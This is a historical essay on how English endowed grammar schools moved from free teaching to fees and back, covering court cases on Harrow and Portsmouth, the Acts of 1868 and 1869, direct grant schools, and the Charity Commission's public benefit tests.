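Historians disagree about how much harm Eldon's ruling did. A. F. Leach, a leading authority on English schools, wrote that it nearly killed half the schools in the country. Bassett thinks this exaggerated, because the ruling did not change the existing procedure. The grammar school at Walsall had already obtained a private Act of Parliament in 1797 to add subjects. Leeds added English, mathematics and elementary geography within a few years of the ruling, mostly after Whiteley's death, and pupil numbers rose. But when the trustees of Highgate School tried to add mathematics in 1838, the judge felt bound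 by Eldon's principle. The ruling seems to have restrained governors who obeyed the law and could not afford a private Act, and it left schools free to charge for everything outside the classics.

The *Grammar Schools Act 1840* partly undid Eldon's work. According to its preamble, the courts had read "grammar" to mean only Greek and Latin, and many schools had therefore stopped fulfilling their founders' intentions. Judges could now add useful subjects, but they could drop Latin or Greek only if the school was too poor to teach them. They also could not change a serving master's duties or pay without his written consent.

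Under the same Act, a court could extend or restrict the right of free admission, by fixing the number of free scholars or the qualifications they needed. The Act did not apply to some of the schools that had moved furthest towards fees. It exempted Manchester, Birmingham and eight of the nine Clarendon schools (all except Shrewsbury), among others.

### Portsmouth: a free school with paying boarders

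In 1822, a court ruling on a Portsmouth grammar school benefited both local children and the schoolmaster. A donor had left property to the Dean and Canons of Christ Church, Oxford, to set up and run the school. In *The Attorney-General v The Dean and Canons of Christ Church*, Sir Thomas Plumer found that the school had not been serving the people it was meant for. He held that it was a free grammar school for the children of Portsmouth's residents, provided that they were Protestants.

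The trustees had raised the salaries of the master and his assistant when the charity's income grew. Plumer disallowed the increase because the school had not been serving its proper purpose. Governors and masters might well have paid attention to such a penalty. Eldon took a more lenient view of masters' rewards.

But Plumer also allowed the master to take boarders and day pupils besides the free scholars, and he limited the number of free scholars, guided by the salary the donor had originally provided. There is some logic in this, because a donor who pays for one master has presumably not offered to teach an unlimited number of boys. But it is hard on later generations, because a charity whose free places depend on a salary fixed long ago can grow richer without having to teach more boys free.

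The Attorney General had therefore won a case against a school that had drifted from its founder's terms, and as a result the school had a legal limit on free places and permission to take paying pupils.

### Harrow: what had John Lyon promised the parish?

Lyon's charter of 1572 created a corporation of six "Keepers and Governors" to hold the school's property. Lyon could make statutes, which the governors had to observe "inviolably" for ever. His statutes of 1591 also required them to pay for a preacher, the tolling of a bell before sermons, help for the poorest householders, scholars at Oxford and Cambridge, and repairs to certain roads. Anything left over was for "poor marriages" and other good causes in the parish.

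The Victoria County History's summary says that fee-paying foreigners must not harm the children of the parish, but Lyon's own rule is less protective. The High Court judge Rajah (2024), in *The Keepers and Governors of the Possessions, Revenues and Goods*, quotes it as allowing as many foreigners as will let "the whole number" be well taught. A parish boy who had been crowded or bullied out of the school would have good evidence of a breach under the summary's version, but Lyon's wording would allow hundreds of foreigners if the school had enough masters for everybody.

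The charter contains a similar ambiguity. It refers to the education of children "of the said Parish" when it recites Lyon's intentions, but the Queen's order that there shall be a school refers only to "Children and Youth" and doesn't mention the parish.

Harrow's free scholars were down to 14 in the early eighteenth century, and later there were fewer. When the parishioners complained in 1806, the Attorney General sued the governors and the headmaster for breaking Lyon's statutes. He alleged that few or no local children now attended because the defendants had admitted so many sons of the nobility and gentry, who had expensive habits and treated the parish boys badly.

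In *Attorney-General v Earl of Clarendon* (1810), Sir William Grant, the Master of the Rolls, rejected the parishioners' complaint as unproven. That alone would have left the parish free to return with better evidence. Grant did more lasting damage to the parishioners' case by deciding that the charity's object was the "perpetual sustentation" of the school, meaning that a grammar school should exist at Harrow for ever, rather than the benefit of the parish's youth.

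Outsiders were therefore as entitled to benefit from the school as local boys, except that they had to pay for their teaching. Their number could grow as long as the place had room for them and all the boys could be well taught. The test of the governors' spending was whether it served the school, not how many parish boys benefited.

Grant had respectable reasons for reading the charter this way. The Queen's words ordering the foundation mention no parish, and Lyon had expressly welcomed foreigners. But Lyon's recited purpose was to teach the children of the parish, he gave free teaching to nobody else, and he directed even his leftover money to local good causes. Grant's reading makes free teaching a privilege for local boys who attend, rather than the reason for having the school. On that reading, a school that stayed open and taught well could hardly breach its purpose by changing whom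 it taught.

Grant did order a scheme for some surplus income that the governors were no longer spending as Lyon had instructed. Nobody carried out the scheme, and the reasons are unknown.

### Why Harrow could not have new purposes in 2024

Parliament abolished the parish's right to free education in the reorganisation that followed the Public Schools Act of 1868. The charter still stated the charity's main purpose in Latin. In 2024 the governors asked Rajah to replace that purpose with "the advancement of education for the public benefit without geographical limitation", to be achieved primarily by maintaining Harrow and its sister school, the John Lyon School. The Attorney General opposed the change and argued that none of the grounds for cy-près applied.

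The governors relied on three of the grounds in section 62. They first argued that the existing purpose used only part of the charity's property. They had no spare cash, but they counted Harrow's brand, its reputation, its knowledge of how to run a boarding school, and some spare teaching time as unused property. Rajah held that "property" in this ground means something a person can own, and that the court must be able to identify the unused part precisely. Nobody can own spare teaching time, and the school was already using the whole of its brand, even though others could use it too.

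The governors also argued that Harrow was no longer a suitable area. They said that the village had become part of London, that free education was available everywhere, and that local children no longer needed a school there. Online teaching, they added, had made location even less important. Rajah accepted that local pupils now gained little more than a convenient school to attend as day pupils. But the governors had no plans to move the school, and local children were still suitable recipients of the small benefit it gave them.

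Finally, the governors said that the purpose had stopped being a suitable and effective use of the property, since the charity could do more without it. Rajah replied that having a better use for the property was not enough. The governors had to show that the existing use no longer worked, and they did not claim that running Harrow had become pointless. Their proposed purpose still put the two schools first.

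Some of the work they hoped to do was probably lawful already. Harrow had received requests to support very disadvantaged children at a primary school in Darwen, Lancashire, and to help set up a sixth-form centre in London. Rajah thought such projects could count as being for the purposes of the schools, because they might improve the schools' reputation and teach their pupils good values. This generous reading follows from Grant's view of the charity, and it allows Harrow to help poor children elsewhere on the ground that doing so benefits its own schools.

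Despite the geographical limit, twelve Harrow-branded schools operate in eleven overseas locations, under licence through a trading subsidiary. Charities often use such subsidiaries, which are companies they own, for business that falls outside their purposes. The governors found the arrangement constraining and wanted to found schools abroad as part of their charitable work. Rajah agreed that the charter did not seem to allow this, but could not see what extra benefit the public would gain. A charity's purposes restrict how it uses its own property much more than they restrict where its trading subsidiary can earn income.

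### What cy-près can and cannot mend

Cy-près suits Lyon's road fund better than his school. It lets a court redirect a fund when others already provide for its purpose, and public authorities now maintain the highways between Harrow and London. The money could have done very little for travellers, and John Lyon's Charity now uses it for grants that help other people.

When a school thrives on fees, by contrast, its buildings are full and its teaching is good, so a judge will find that its purpose has not failed. Cy-près lets a court change purposes only when they no longer work, so the court cannot use it even if local families have lost everything the founder gave them. In the 2024 case, the same rule stopped a rich school from widening its purposes. The rule could not have helped anyone who wanted to narrow them again to the boys of the parish.

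Earlier changes make it even harder to return to the founder's terms. Because section 62 starts from a charity's current purposes, Rajah had to read Lyon's intention in light of Parliament's later changes. He described the spirit of the gift as the education of children, including local children, through a school at Harrow, and held that the purposes now offered local children a more limited benefit than Lyon's free teaching.

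A suit to enforce the founder's terms was the remedy designed for drift, but it had failed at Harrow in 1810. Such a suit works best when the terms name the people to be served, as Plumer thought Portsmouth's did, and state clearly what those people are to receive. If the terms can be read as requiring only that the institution continue, governors can satisfy them by making it prosper.

Harrow's governors may still obtain their wider purpose. In *The Keepers and Governors of the Free Grammar School of John Lyon* (Rajah, 2025), the same judge considered how the charter could be amended. English courts do not normally override a royal charter or an Act of Parliament. Counsel for the Attorney General argued that the charter had lost its force in 1874, when a new corporation took over all the property of the old one. Rajah disagreed, reasoning that the new body had replaced the old much as one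 trustee replaces another, and that the property had remained bound to the charter's purposes.

He identified two ways to amend the charter. If one of the cy-près grounds applies, a court can make a cy-près scheme, which takes effect only when the monarch amends the charter by an Order in Council, a formal order made with the Privy Council. Alternatively, the governors can pass a resolution if the charter gives them no power to make the change and they are satisfied that it is "expedient in the interests of the charity". The resolution also needs an Order in Council, but the governors do not have to show that the old purpose has failed.

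Only the school can start either procedure. The monarch amends the charter after a court scheme only if the corporation applies, and only the governors can pass the resolution. The families of Harrow therefore cannot use either procedure to ask for their free places back.

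## Why did Parliament's reforms of 1868 and 1869 end free places?

Parliament, unlike the Court of Chancery, could replace a founder's terms while they were still workable. It used this power in Acts of 1868 and 1869, after fifty years of complaints that masters were taking charities' money and teaching no free scholars. The royal commissions behind the Acts had both advised against free places as a local right. The Acts gave new governors and officials the power to follow that advice, though neither Act ordered any school to charge fees.

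### Inquiries that stopped short of the leading schools

Henry Brougham's 1816 parliamentary report on the schooling of London's poor called for an investigation of mismanaged charities. Two years later he blamed misappropriation more than carelessness, and introduced a Bill for a commission to examine educational charities first and then all the others. Parliament meant the commission to last two years but kept renewing it, and by 1837 it had produced 32 reports.

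The commission never examined Eton, Winchester, Westminster, Harrow, Rugby or Charterhouse. Lowe reports that the bishops in the House of Lords insisted on leaving them out because of their "national significance". In 1835 the radical MP Daniel Harvey complained that the Lords had protected the institutions whose abuses had prompted the inquiry. Harrow's parishioners, who had lost their lawsuit in 1810, could not expect an official investigation either.

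In the 1830s the Whigs wanted elected town councils to oversee charities. The Tory leader Robert Peel replied that no one would be able to control a popular body, and his party feared that Protestants outside the Church of England would use the councils to take over Church schools. Lowe blames this resistance for delaying reform by seventeen years. The Charity Commission, which Parliament created in 1853 to supervise charities, did not answer to local voters.

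The Charity Commission gave small charities a cheaper alternative to Chancery. Eton and Winchester were exempt, and the Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, who had been at Harrow, told the Commons that improvements at such schools were a matter for their masters and governors. Even with ordinary schools, the commissioners could start a reform themselves only in the smaller charities, and they could not plan for several schools together. For anything more they needed a special Act. William Forster, the minister in charge of the 1869 Bill, said in a speech printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that they had got only eighteen Bills through Parliament in fifteen years, nine of them about schools. Forster was asking for stronger powers, but the figures support his case.

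### The Clarendon Commission and the Harrow petition

According to an MP's account in Hansard, an angry controversy in the press about Eton finally led to an inquiry into the leading schools. In 1861 the government appointed a royal commission under Lord Clarendon to examine nine of them: the six that Brougham's commission had left alone, plus Shrewsbury, St Paul's and Merchant Taylors'. Clarendon's commission reported in 1864.

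The commissioners took detailed evidence about Harrow from its headmaster and others, but the Victoria County History notes that no witness represented the parishioners. The commissioners objected to having two classes of boy in one school. Their remedy was to abolish free education for local boys and provide a separate school for tradesmen's sons.

Harrow already had the beginnings of one. In 1849 the governors refused the parishioners' request for a commercial school, and the headmaster, Charles Vaughan, then opened one at his own expense in an old coach-house. This "English Form" taught Latin free and charged £5 a year for everything else. Parents who used it had to give up their sons' rights as free scholars, and its pupils were not allowed to mix with boys from the main school.

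A Bill of 1865 would have put the commission's proposal into law. Under it, only parents already living in the parish would keep the right to free education, and only for children born within the next ten years. Hansard reports that in the Lords debate of 4 April, Lord Salisbury presented a petition from Harrow against the Bill. He said that John Lyon had meant to educate the sons of "poor and respectable inhabitants", and that the Bill would entirely disregard that intention. Salisbury admitted that the free scholars had not lately received everything Lyon had promised them.

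Lord Ellenborough, who presented a similar petition from Rugby, argued that a free place was a kind of property. He said the people of Rugby had held it for nearly 300 years under a deed, several Acts of Parliament and a series of court decrees, and the Bill would take it away without compensation. He mentioned a distinguished official of the East India Company who had attended the school with five brothers, and whose nine years there cost his father no more than £100. Another man had sent seven sons. Ellenborough estimated that each of these men had benefited by £500 or more. He added that his own grandfather, a clergyman of small means, could not have educated his sons without the foundation at Charterhouse. One of those sons became Chief Justice and two became bishops.

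These examples strongly supported compensating families who lost free places, but gave little reason to keep the places as charity. If free places were worth most to officials and clergymen with large families, reformers could abolish the places and still claim to be taking nothing from the poor. Treating free places as property also protected only people who already had a right to them. The *Public Schools Act 1868* preserved the rights of everyone then living in Harrow parish, or within five miles of Rugby School, and dropped the ten-year limit on births. It did not protect families who arrived later or the next generation.

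### What Harrow put in place of the old right

The Act required each school's existing governors to decide the make-up of a new governing body, or leave the task to special commissioners appointed by Parliament. The new governors could open the foundation to boys from elsewhere, make entry depend on an examination, and reduce the number of free scholars or their privileges whenever changed circumstances made this "expedient". They could also set the fees for the other boys.

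The Act gave the governors wide discretion over what to propose, though not quite the complete independence that Lowe describes. As procedural safeguards, they had to advertise changes locally, listen to objections from those affected, and get their new statutes approved by the special commissioners and the Queen in Council.

Harrow's new statutes, published in The London Gazette in March 1874, replaced the right to free teaching with scholarships called Foundation Exhibitions. The governors awarded these by competitive examination to boys aged 12 to 14 whose parents had lived in the parish for at least two years. They set the number and value of the scholarships according to the money available, and made no award if no candidate was good enough.

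The parish therefore kept a preference but was no longer entitled to free places. Under the two-year rule, prosperous families could still move to Harrow to seek an exhibition, as such families had done for free places, and the examination favoured boys whose parents had paid for good teaching.

Other local boys could attend the Lower School of John Lyon, which replaced the English Form in 1876. The statutes provided for boys to move from the Lower School to Harrow, and gave any of them born in the parish first claim on a university scholarship of £20 a year. Rugby made a similar division. Its statutes, also in The London Gazette, provided for a "subordinate school" named after Rugby's founder, Lawrence Sheriff.

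### The reformers' case against free places

The Schools Inquiry Commission, often called the Taunton Commission after its chairman, began work in December 1864, with Forster among its members. It planned a national system with three grades of school, divided by the age at which boys left and, in practice, by class. The first grade would prepare boys for university, the second would prepare them for business and the newer professions, and the third would take the sons of small farmers, shopkeepers and skilled workmen until they were 14 or 15.

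The commission objected to "indiscriminate" free places, which went to any boy who lived in the right area or had a trustee's favour. At Bath, 50 of the 65 boys paid nothing, and the trustees had chosen them after much canvassing by parents. Most were the sons of small tradesmen who, in the inspector's opinion, did not value the expensive education and could easily have paid for the cheaper kind they preferred. Stamford had more than £500 a year from its endowment, two industrious masters and 80 boys, all taught free. Two or three were making useful progress in classics, and many of the others were getting no more than an elementary education.

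Free places could damage other schools too. At King Edward's School in Birmingham, each governor nominated boys for free places, and parents who hoped for a nomination saw little point in paying for good teaching in the meantime. As a result, good preparatory schools had almost disappeared from the town. One boy of 16, whose parents were rich enough to keep a carriage, could not read and write well enough to be admitted to King Edward's.

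The Schools Inquiry Commission compared all this to indiscriminate almsgiving and listed fifteen well-known people who agreed, including the philosopher John Stuart Mill. It also claimed to be on the founders' side, arguing that they had wanted a higher education to be within reach of a clever poor boy, and that a school filled with beginners could not give him one.

Free admission was only one possible cause of the bad teaching. The commission also proposed to deal with masters who could not be dismissed, inactive governors and entrance tests that were not enforced. Those changes might have improved a well-endowed free school considerably without any fees.

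The commission wanted to change the order of spending so that the endowment first provided and maintained good buildings, because parents could afford fees that covered the teaching but not the rent as well. Free places should go to boys who won them, and there should be no more of them than the endowment could pay for at the school's normal fee. The commission also suggested requiring the better schools to take one pupil in 40 free and one in 20 at half price. In a school of 200, that would be five free pupils and ten paying half.

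This plan changed who benefited from the endowment. Spending the money on buildings lowered fees for every family that could pay the remainder, but did not help families that could not. The commission could reply that more children would get a decent education. Birmingham's headmaster likewise told Forster that if he could charge every pupil beyond the 1,500 whom the charity could afford to teach free, he expected to educate three-quarters of the town's children within a few years.

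### Could a poor boy win a place?

The commission answered at length the objection that examinations would favour boys who had already had good teaching. It accepted that a test of spoken French would favour a boy whose parents could send him to France. But it said young boys should be examined in ordinary subjects such as arithmetic, in which the son of a peer could get no better teaching than the son of a peasant. Once schools had improved a little, it argued, success would depend on talent and hard work.

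The Taunton Commission refused to reserve free places for the poor. It argued that other boys would look down on a scholar admitted because he was poor, but would respect one who had beaten them in a competition. It also argued that poverty was hard to define, since a gentleman with poor health and a large family might have less to spare than a well-paid workman. Finally, it held that if a boy was to rise into a higher class, the best test of his fitness was a competition against boys already in it.

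Some of the commission's own evidence, however, suggested that selection favoured boys from richer families, as its critics expected. The *Report on the Duke's School, Alnwick, 1868* describes a school that had cut its numbers from 200 to 100 and become much better. A local correspondent complained that very many of the boys now came from the "opulent classes", and that the school took hardly anyone who was not already partly educated. This was one person's complaint, and the inspector thought the change had been wise.

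The commission's model was Doncaster's grammar school, which had ten scholars chosen by examination. The table compares the scheme that created their places with the arrangements an earlier inquiry had found at the school.

| | 1827 | Under the scheme of 1862 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have a free place | Any son of a freeman of the town, for classics only | Winners of an examination for boys at the town's elementary schools |
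| Free scholars | 7 | 10, in a school of 144 |
| Charges to free scholars | A quarterly fee for writing and accounts | None for tuition |
| Town corporation's payment | £8 a year in all | £25 a year for each free scholar |

The number of free scholars rose slightly, but freemen's sons lost a right that had no fixed limit. The new places probably reached poorer families than the old ones had, partly because the corporation's payments made such boys worth taking, and partly because the competition was not open to all classes, although the commission praised open competition. The candidates came from elementary schools, where few gentlemen sent their sons, and the papers covered what those schools taught.

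The commission did recommend something similar elsewhere in its report. It said third-grade schools should have exhibitions that would take their best pupils to a higher school. It expected richer families to mostly avoid third-grade schools, so the money would reach boys who needed it. Forster extended the idea to elementary schools. He told the Commons that exhibitions won at the school a boy was leaving, rather than at the one he hoped to enter, would make a "ladder" for the clever son of a working man.

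Even Forster expected only "comparatively exceptional cases" in which a working man's child was suited to higher education and his parents could let him stay at school. A free place did not replace the wages that a boy of 14 could earn. Selection by merit might therefore be fairer than patronage but still leave most poor families with nothing from the endowment.

### The Endowed Schools Act

The *Endowed Schools Act 1869* gave a new body of commissioners power to replace the trusts of an educational endowment in whatever way would best advance the education of boys and girls. They could merge or divide endowments, or remove a school's governors. They did not have to show that the founder's purpose had failed. The test of success under the Act was whether education in general advanced, with no special mention of the poor.

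The procedure was at least public. The commissioners published each draft scheme locally, allowed two months for objections, and held a local inquiry if they thought one necessary. The scheme then went to the government's education department and on to Parliament, where either House could reject it within forty days.

The 1869 Act, like the 1868 Act, firmly protected existing beneficiaries. A scheme had to preserve or compensate the interests of children already on a foundation and of masters appointed before a set date. Governors could also claim compensation for a right of patronage that they could have sold. But the commissioners only had to give "due regard" to the educational interests of a class of people who were losing a privilege, such as the children of a particular parish. A free grammar school could therefore become a fee-charging one with a few scholarships, as long as the commissioners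 had considered the parish's needs.

Girls gained most clearly from the change. The Schools Inquiry Commission had found only thirteen secondary schools for girls in England, and the Act required the commissioners to extend endowments to girls as far as was convenient. According to Claridge (2017), in *BGS Formation to 1882*, the Free Grammar School at Bradford was the first of the old trusts they dealt with. Their scheme divided the foundation into a boys' branch and a girls' branch, and required the governors to set aside £200 a year for the girls within three years, with another £50 a year to follow when a former master's pension ended. Strict enforcement of founders' terms would seldom have provided such funding for girls.

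The 1869 Act exempted from the new commissioners the seven schools named in section 3 of the 1868 Act: Eton, Winchester, Westminster, Charterhouse, Harrow, Rugby and Shrewsbury. Lowe says that it exempted all nine of Clarendon's schools, but the 1868 Act left out St Paul's and Merchant Taylors' because they had argued successfully that they were private in law. The mistake is easy to make because Parliament had listed all nine in a temporary Act of 1864.

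Because St Paul's stayed out of the first Act, it was not exempt from the second, and Forster included it in his figures for the grammar schools. He left out Merchant Taylors', which may have been exempt on other grounds, since the second Act also exempted schools supported by funds that their governors could spend on something other than education. It exempted choir schools and most elementary schools with a government grant as well. The commissioners also needed the governors' consent to change an endowment less than fifty years old.

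Forster warned the Commons that good classical schools had an "almost irresistible tendency" to fill up with the children of the rich, because they raised their fees as they improved. He said that unless the law prevented it, richer parents would take over the reformed schools too, and poor boys would be "elbowed out". To prevent this, he relied on exhibitions for boys from humbler schools and a fixed leaving age that would keep each school in its grade.

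The Schools Inquiry Commission had also wanted a permanent system for inspecting the schools after their reform. Forster left this out of the Bill, though he acknowledged that without some supervision the schools would probably decline again. For the time being he gave the task of supervising them to the Charity Commission, which he had just described as overworked and short of powers.

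## Why did some endowed schools become free again?

Most of the endowed schools that became free again did so because the state took over their costs. In 1895 the endowments available for secondary education in England brought in about £735,000 a year, according to *The Board of Education* by Selby-Bigge, a former education official. By then local councils were distributing money from a tax on spirits, which eventually exceeded the income from all the endowments combined.

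According to resource dependence theory, schools that had come to serve fee-payers should have begun to serve the state once it was paying them. Their teaching changed first. In the early 1900s the Board of Education, the government department for schools, paid more for a mainly scientific course than for a literary one. Partington (1967), in *The history of the system of direct grants to secondary schools*, reports that by 1903 the Board recognised 226 schools for the scientific course and 160 for the literary one, because poor grammar schools needed the higher grant to stay solvent. A century earlier, Lord Eldon had stopped the Leeds trustees from spending their endowment on modern subjects.

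### Free places as a condition of grant

The Education Act 1902 made county and borough councils responsible for secondary education. These new local education authorities could open schools or support existing ones, and a school run by a charity could take grants from its local authority, the Board of Education or both. The grants did not at first make schools free, because the Board usually required a secondary school to charge at least £3 a year. It was more concerned with the quality of schools than with how many children could attend them.

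In 1907 a Liberal government raised the grant, but to get the higher rate a fee-charging school had to offer free places each year, normally a quarter of its admissions. These went to children who had spent at least two years at a public elementary school and could pass an entrance test. Schools already receiving grants could refuse and stay on the old terms, as a minister explained in Hansard (1910). But refusing became more expensive as costs and grants rose. In 1918 a writer in the Church Times predicted that schools on the lower rate would lose the best teachers and eventually have to leave the national system.

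Most schools accepted. Hansard (1912) lists 937 schools subject to the rule, of which 812 had to offer the full quarter and 124 could offer between 10 and 20 per cent. Goward (1981), in *English Grammar Schools Before and After 1902*, traced 304 ancient endowed schools and found that most gave up their autonomy to get the larger grants. She thought they became almost indistinguishable from the councils' own schools and developed in ways their founders had not intended.

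The rule had only a modest effect on the number of free pupils. The Departmental Committee on Scholarships and Free Places (1920) reported that former elementary pupils with free places already made up 24 per cent of pupils at grant-aided schools before the rule. The share rose to 27 per cent at once and to over 32 per cent within four years. Local authorities had been buying more and more places since the 1890s. They funded fewer than 2,500 scholarships in 1895 and more than 23,500 in 1906, including those for future teachers. By 1918–19 they were paying for almost three-quarters of the 72,000 or so free places, and school governors for less than a quarter.

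Opponents of the rule had warned that free pupils would drive away boarders and even paying day pupils. The committee found that the schools had "gained rather than lost". A headmaster who had led a deputation against the rule later called free places an unqualified success. As at Doncaster in the 1860s, schools were more willing to welcome poor children when someone else paid for them.

The 1907 regulations also limited governors' control by requiring a majority of representative governors and setting rules about the religious beliefs of governors and staff. Partington says that schools on the lower grant objected to these conditions more than to free places. In 1919 the Board dropped the religious rules and asked only that the local authority appoint a third of the governors. These and related changes brought another 41 schools onto the grant list.

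Parliament also passed an Act in 1919 that let governors applying for a grant have the founder's terms suspended or modified where they conflicted with the grant's conditions. The changes lasted as long as the grant did. Governors did not have to show that the founder's purpose had failed, as they would have under cy-près.

### The schools that stopped charging in 1944

From 1926 a charity's school had to choose between a grant from central government and one from its local authority. Of Goward's 304 schools, 59 chose the central government grant, and most of the others chose the local authority grant. The choice had large consequences in 1944 that governors could hardly have foreseen.

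The Education Act 1944 extended secondary education to all children and abolished fees in schools that local authorities maintained. Most of the charity schools that had been taking local grants joined this system as "voluntary" schools. The charities still helped run them, while the state paid the running costs and most or all of the cost of new buildings. Most of Goward's schools therefore probably stopped charging fees.

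These schools were free again, but to different children. They had once been open to a parish or to all comers. In the 1950s, grammar schools admitted roughly the top fifth of children, selected at about the age of 11, so local children had not regained their right to free teaching even though public money now paid for it.

The 231 schools with central grants could join the same system, become independent, or apply for a new form of direct grant that let them keep some paying pupils. According to the Public Schools Commission's *Second Report* (1970), 35 became independent, and the government accepted 160 of the 196 that applied for the new grant. Four schools from the local authorities' list and 15 later additions brought the total number of direct grant schools to 179.

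### The direct grant schools

A direct grant school had to give at least a quarter of its places free to children from state primary schools. Local authorities usually paid for these places, though the governors could pay instead. An authority could reserve another quarter of the places, or more if the governors agreed. Parents paid fees for the rest, but the school charged poorer families less for day pupils, and central government paid the difference. Central government also paid the school a grant for every pupil.

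In 1967–68 the schools received about 42 per cent of their income from central government, 34 per cent from local authorities and 22 per cent from parents. Less than 3 per cent came from other sources, mainly endowments. Of the 101,236 pupils in January 1968, the governors were paying for 1,502 and local authorities for 60,550.

Free places did not go mainly to the poor. Half of the pupils whose places the authorities bought had fathers in professional or managerial jobs. Across all pupils, only one in thirteen came from the family of a semi-skilled or unskilled worker. The authorities paid for children who did well in tests, and the schools admitted them. This fits the theory, but it also means that a school can do what a public funder pays for without doing much for poor families.

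In 1965 a Labour government asked local authorities to reorganise their schools as comprehensives, which take children of all abilities, and to discuss the change with the direct grant schools. By September 1969 about 170 of the 178 remaining schools were still taking pupils from at least one authority on the old terms. Only 31 had agreed new terms with any authority, and some of these differed only slightly from the old ones.

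Schools that got three-quarters of their income from the state had largely kept their admissions policies despite the government's request to change them, possibly because the government had not yet made the money depend on the change. Public funders also disagreed, since some local authorities opposed comprehensive schools and others changed their policy after elections. A few schools considered joining the state system but concluded that they could not repay their debts without fees.

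### The choice of 1975

Labour began to withdraw the grant in 1975. *Phasing out of direct grants to grammar schools* (Department of Education and Science, 1975) sets out the terms. A school had until the end of the year to declare that it intended to join the state system and stop selecting pupils by ability. Otherwise it would get no grant for pupils admitted from September 1976, though it would still get the grant for those already there. For schools that joined, the government offered to cover certain building debts that the schools had been repaying out of fees.

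Hansard (1978) lists all 174 schools then in existence and what became of them. 119 were becoming independent, 51 had asked to join the state system and four had closed. By March 1978, 18 of the 51 had joined and 28 were due to follow. The state system had not accepted the other five.

Nearly all the schools that asked to join were Roman Catholic, and the Public Schools Commission's figures from the late 1960s may help explain why.

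| | Catholic direct grant schools | All direct grant schools |
|---|---|---|
| Places paid for by local authorities | 86% | 60% |
| Pupils from professional or managerial families | 37% | about 60% |
| Pupils from semi-skilled or unskilled workers' families | 16% | about 8% |

The right-hand column includes the Catholic schools, so the gap between them and the other schools was wider than the table suggests.

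The Catholic schools also lacked endowments and had heavier debts than most. But demand for fee-paying places probably mattered more than endowments, which supplied too little of the other schools' income to have paid for independence. A school whose local authority paid for nine pupils in ten would have had to replace almost all of them with fee-payers, while one that already filled half its places with fee-payers had established demand.

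The schools also differed in more than money. The churches responsible for most voluntary schools had said they did not oppose comprehensive education in principle. The Catholic schools were less academically selective than the best-known direct grant schools, so they had less to give up. They could also work with Catholic schools already in the state system.

Schools in Manchester made different choices under the same national terms and the same local authority. Four Catholic schools (Loreto, Notre Dame, The Hollies and Xaverian) joined the state system in 1977, while Manchester Grammar School and three other non-Catholic schools became independent. St Bede's also became independent although it was Catholic, so a school's religion did not by itself determine its choice.

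Because the governors made the choice, these figures cannot show how much the source of money influenced it. A religious order that wanted to educate working-class Catholics might have accepted many local authority pupils in the 1960s and joined the state system in the 1970s for that same reason. Its school would then seem to have joined because it depended on public money, even if money had not affected the decision. The comparison does show that large public grants did not keep most schools in partnership with the state once it asked them to give up both fees and selection.

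Voluntary schools that gave up fees in the 1940s rarely started charging again, although they too were under pressure to become comprehensive. Hansard (1976) records only two such grammar schools that appeared to be leaving the state system to become independent in the two years to April 1976. The voluntary schools had no fee income to fall back on, and some of their governors may have been content with the state system.

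Most of the old free grammar schools that had kept their paying pupils became independent, including those at Leeds, Manchester, Birmingham, Bradford and Monmouth, and the Portsmouth school that a judge had declared free in 1822. The choice of 1975 therefore did little to make ancient endowed schools free again. For many of them, it ended a period in which the state had paid for a large share of their pupils.

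### A school on each side

St Anthony's, a Catholic girls' school in Sunderland, was one of the first four direct grant schools to join the state system, in 1976. By 1970, when most direct grant schools had changed little, it had already arranged to take girls of all abilities. The threat to withdraw the grant therefore cannot explain why the school stopped selecting by ability. At most, the threat affected the school's legal status and when it joined the state system.

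The founder of Manchester Grammar School endowed it in 1515 to teach able boys free, whatever their background. In *Independent Grammar Schools in Northern England in Historical Context*, Aspinall (2015), a former pupil, describes how the trustees introduced fees in 1867 while keeping the school's 250 free places. New entrance examinations favoured boys who had been to private preparatory schools. After 1944, local authorities paid for a steady supply of able boys to attend, on a scale that one of the school's historians says was unmatched before or since.

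As comprehensive schools spread, the school's head, Peter Mason, said that it would try to co-operate with the state but must be ready to "exist on our own". It became independent rather than give up academic selection. The founder had wanted able boys to be taught free, so this can be read as loyalty to him, because the school kept selecting able boys, or as a departure from his wishes, because it no longer taught them all free. The governors could not do both without outside money.

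### Buying places again, 1980 to 1997

In 1980 a Conservative government created the Assisted Places Scheme, under which the state paid all or part of some pupils' fees at independent schools, depending on their parents' income. Former direct grant schools took about two-thirds of the places. Manchester Grammar School applied for enough places to fill a quarter of its yearly intake, and by 1987 it had 280 boys on the scheme.

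Labour regarded the scheme as a subsidy for the middle class and ended it after winning the 1997 election. Manchester Grammar School turned to private donors and by 2013 had raised enough for 220 bursaries, which pay some or all of a pupil's fees. It had the advantages of a famous name, many former pupils and a location in a large city.

Three less fortunate schools on the Lancashire coast, King Edward VII and Queen Mary in Lytham and Arnold in Blackpool, had chosen independence in the 1970s. Aspinall, who interviewed the headmaster of their successor, reports that when assisted places ended, too few local families could pay full fees. This is better evidence of dependence on state money than the choices of 1975, because the schools had not chosen to lose the money. They eventually merged on the King Edward site, and the other two sites were put up for sale.

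## What must a fee-charging school do today to remain a charity?

When the Assisted Places Scheme ended, fee-charging schools had to fund free places themselves, and no statute specified how many a charity had to offer. The Charities Act 2006 did not set a number either. It required every charitable purpose to be "for the public benefit" and barred courts from presuming that any purpose, even education, met this test. But it kept the meaning judges had already given "public benefit", and they had never settled what that meant for a school funded by fees. The same rule now appears in the Charities Act 2011.

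Parliament left the Charity Commission to explain the requirement in guidance, which governors had to take into account.

### The first five schools

In 2008 the Commission issued guidance telling charities not to let their fees unreasonably restrict who could benefit, or exclude people in poverty from the opportunity to benefit. It then assessed twelve charities, five of them schools. Civil Society's *Commission starts programme of public benefit assessments* names the five as Manchester Grammar School, Manor House School, Pangbourne College, St Anselm's and Highfield Priory.

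St Anselm's, in Derbyshire, and Highfield Priory, in Lancashire, failed the public benefit test in July 2009. Civil Society's *Three charities fail public benefit test* (2009) reports that they had twelve months to produce a plan for helping people who could not afford the fees. The main criticism, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, was that neither school gave any full bursaries. Manchester Grammar School, which had been raising money for bursaries since the 1990s, passed the test.

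The education magazine Tes complained that the Commission had ignored clubs, shared swimming pools and other help for local children, and apparently judged the schools on bursaries alone. The Commission replied in Tes (2009) that it considered every benefit related to a charity's aims. Both schools later passed the public benefit test. According to Civil Society's *Charities meet public benefit requirements by increasing subsidies*, their plans combined new bursaries, paid for by fundraising, with educational benefits for the local community.

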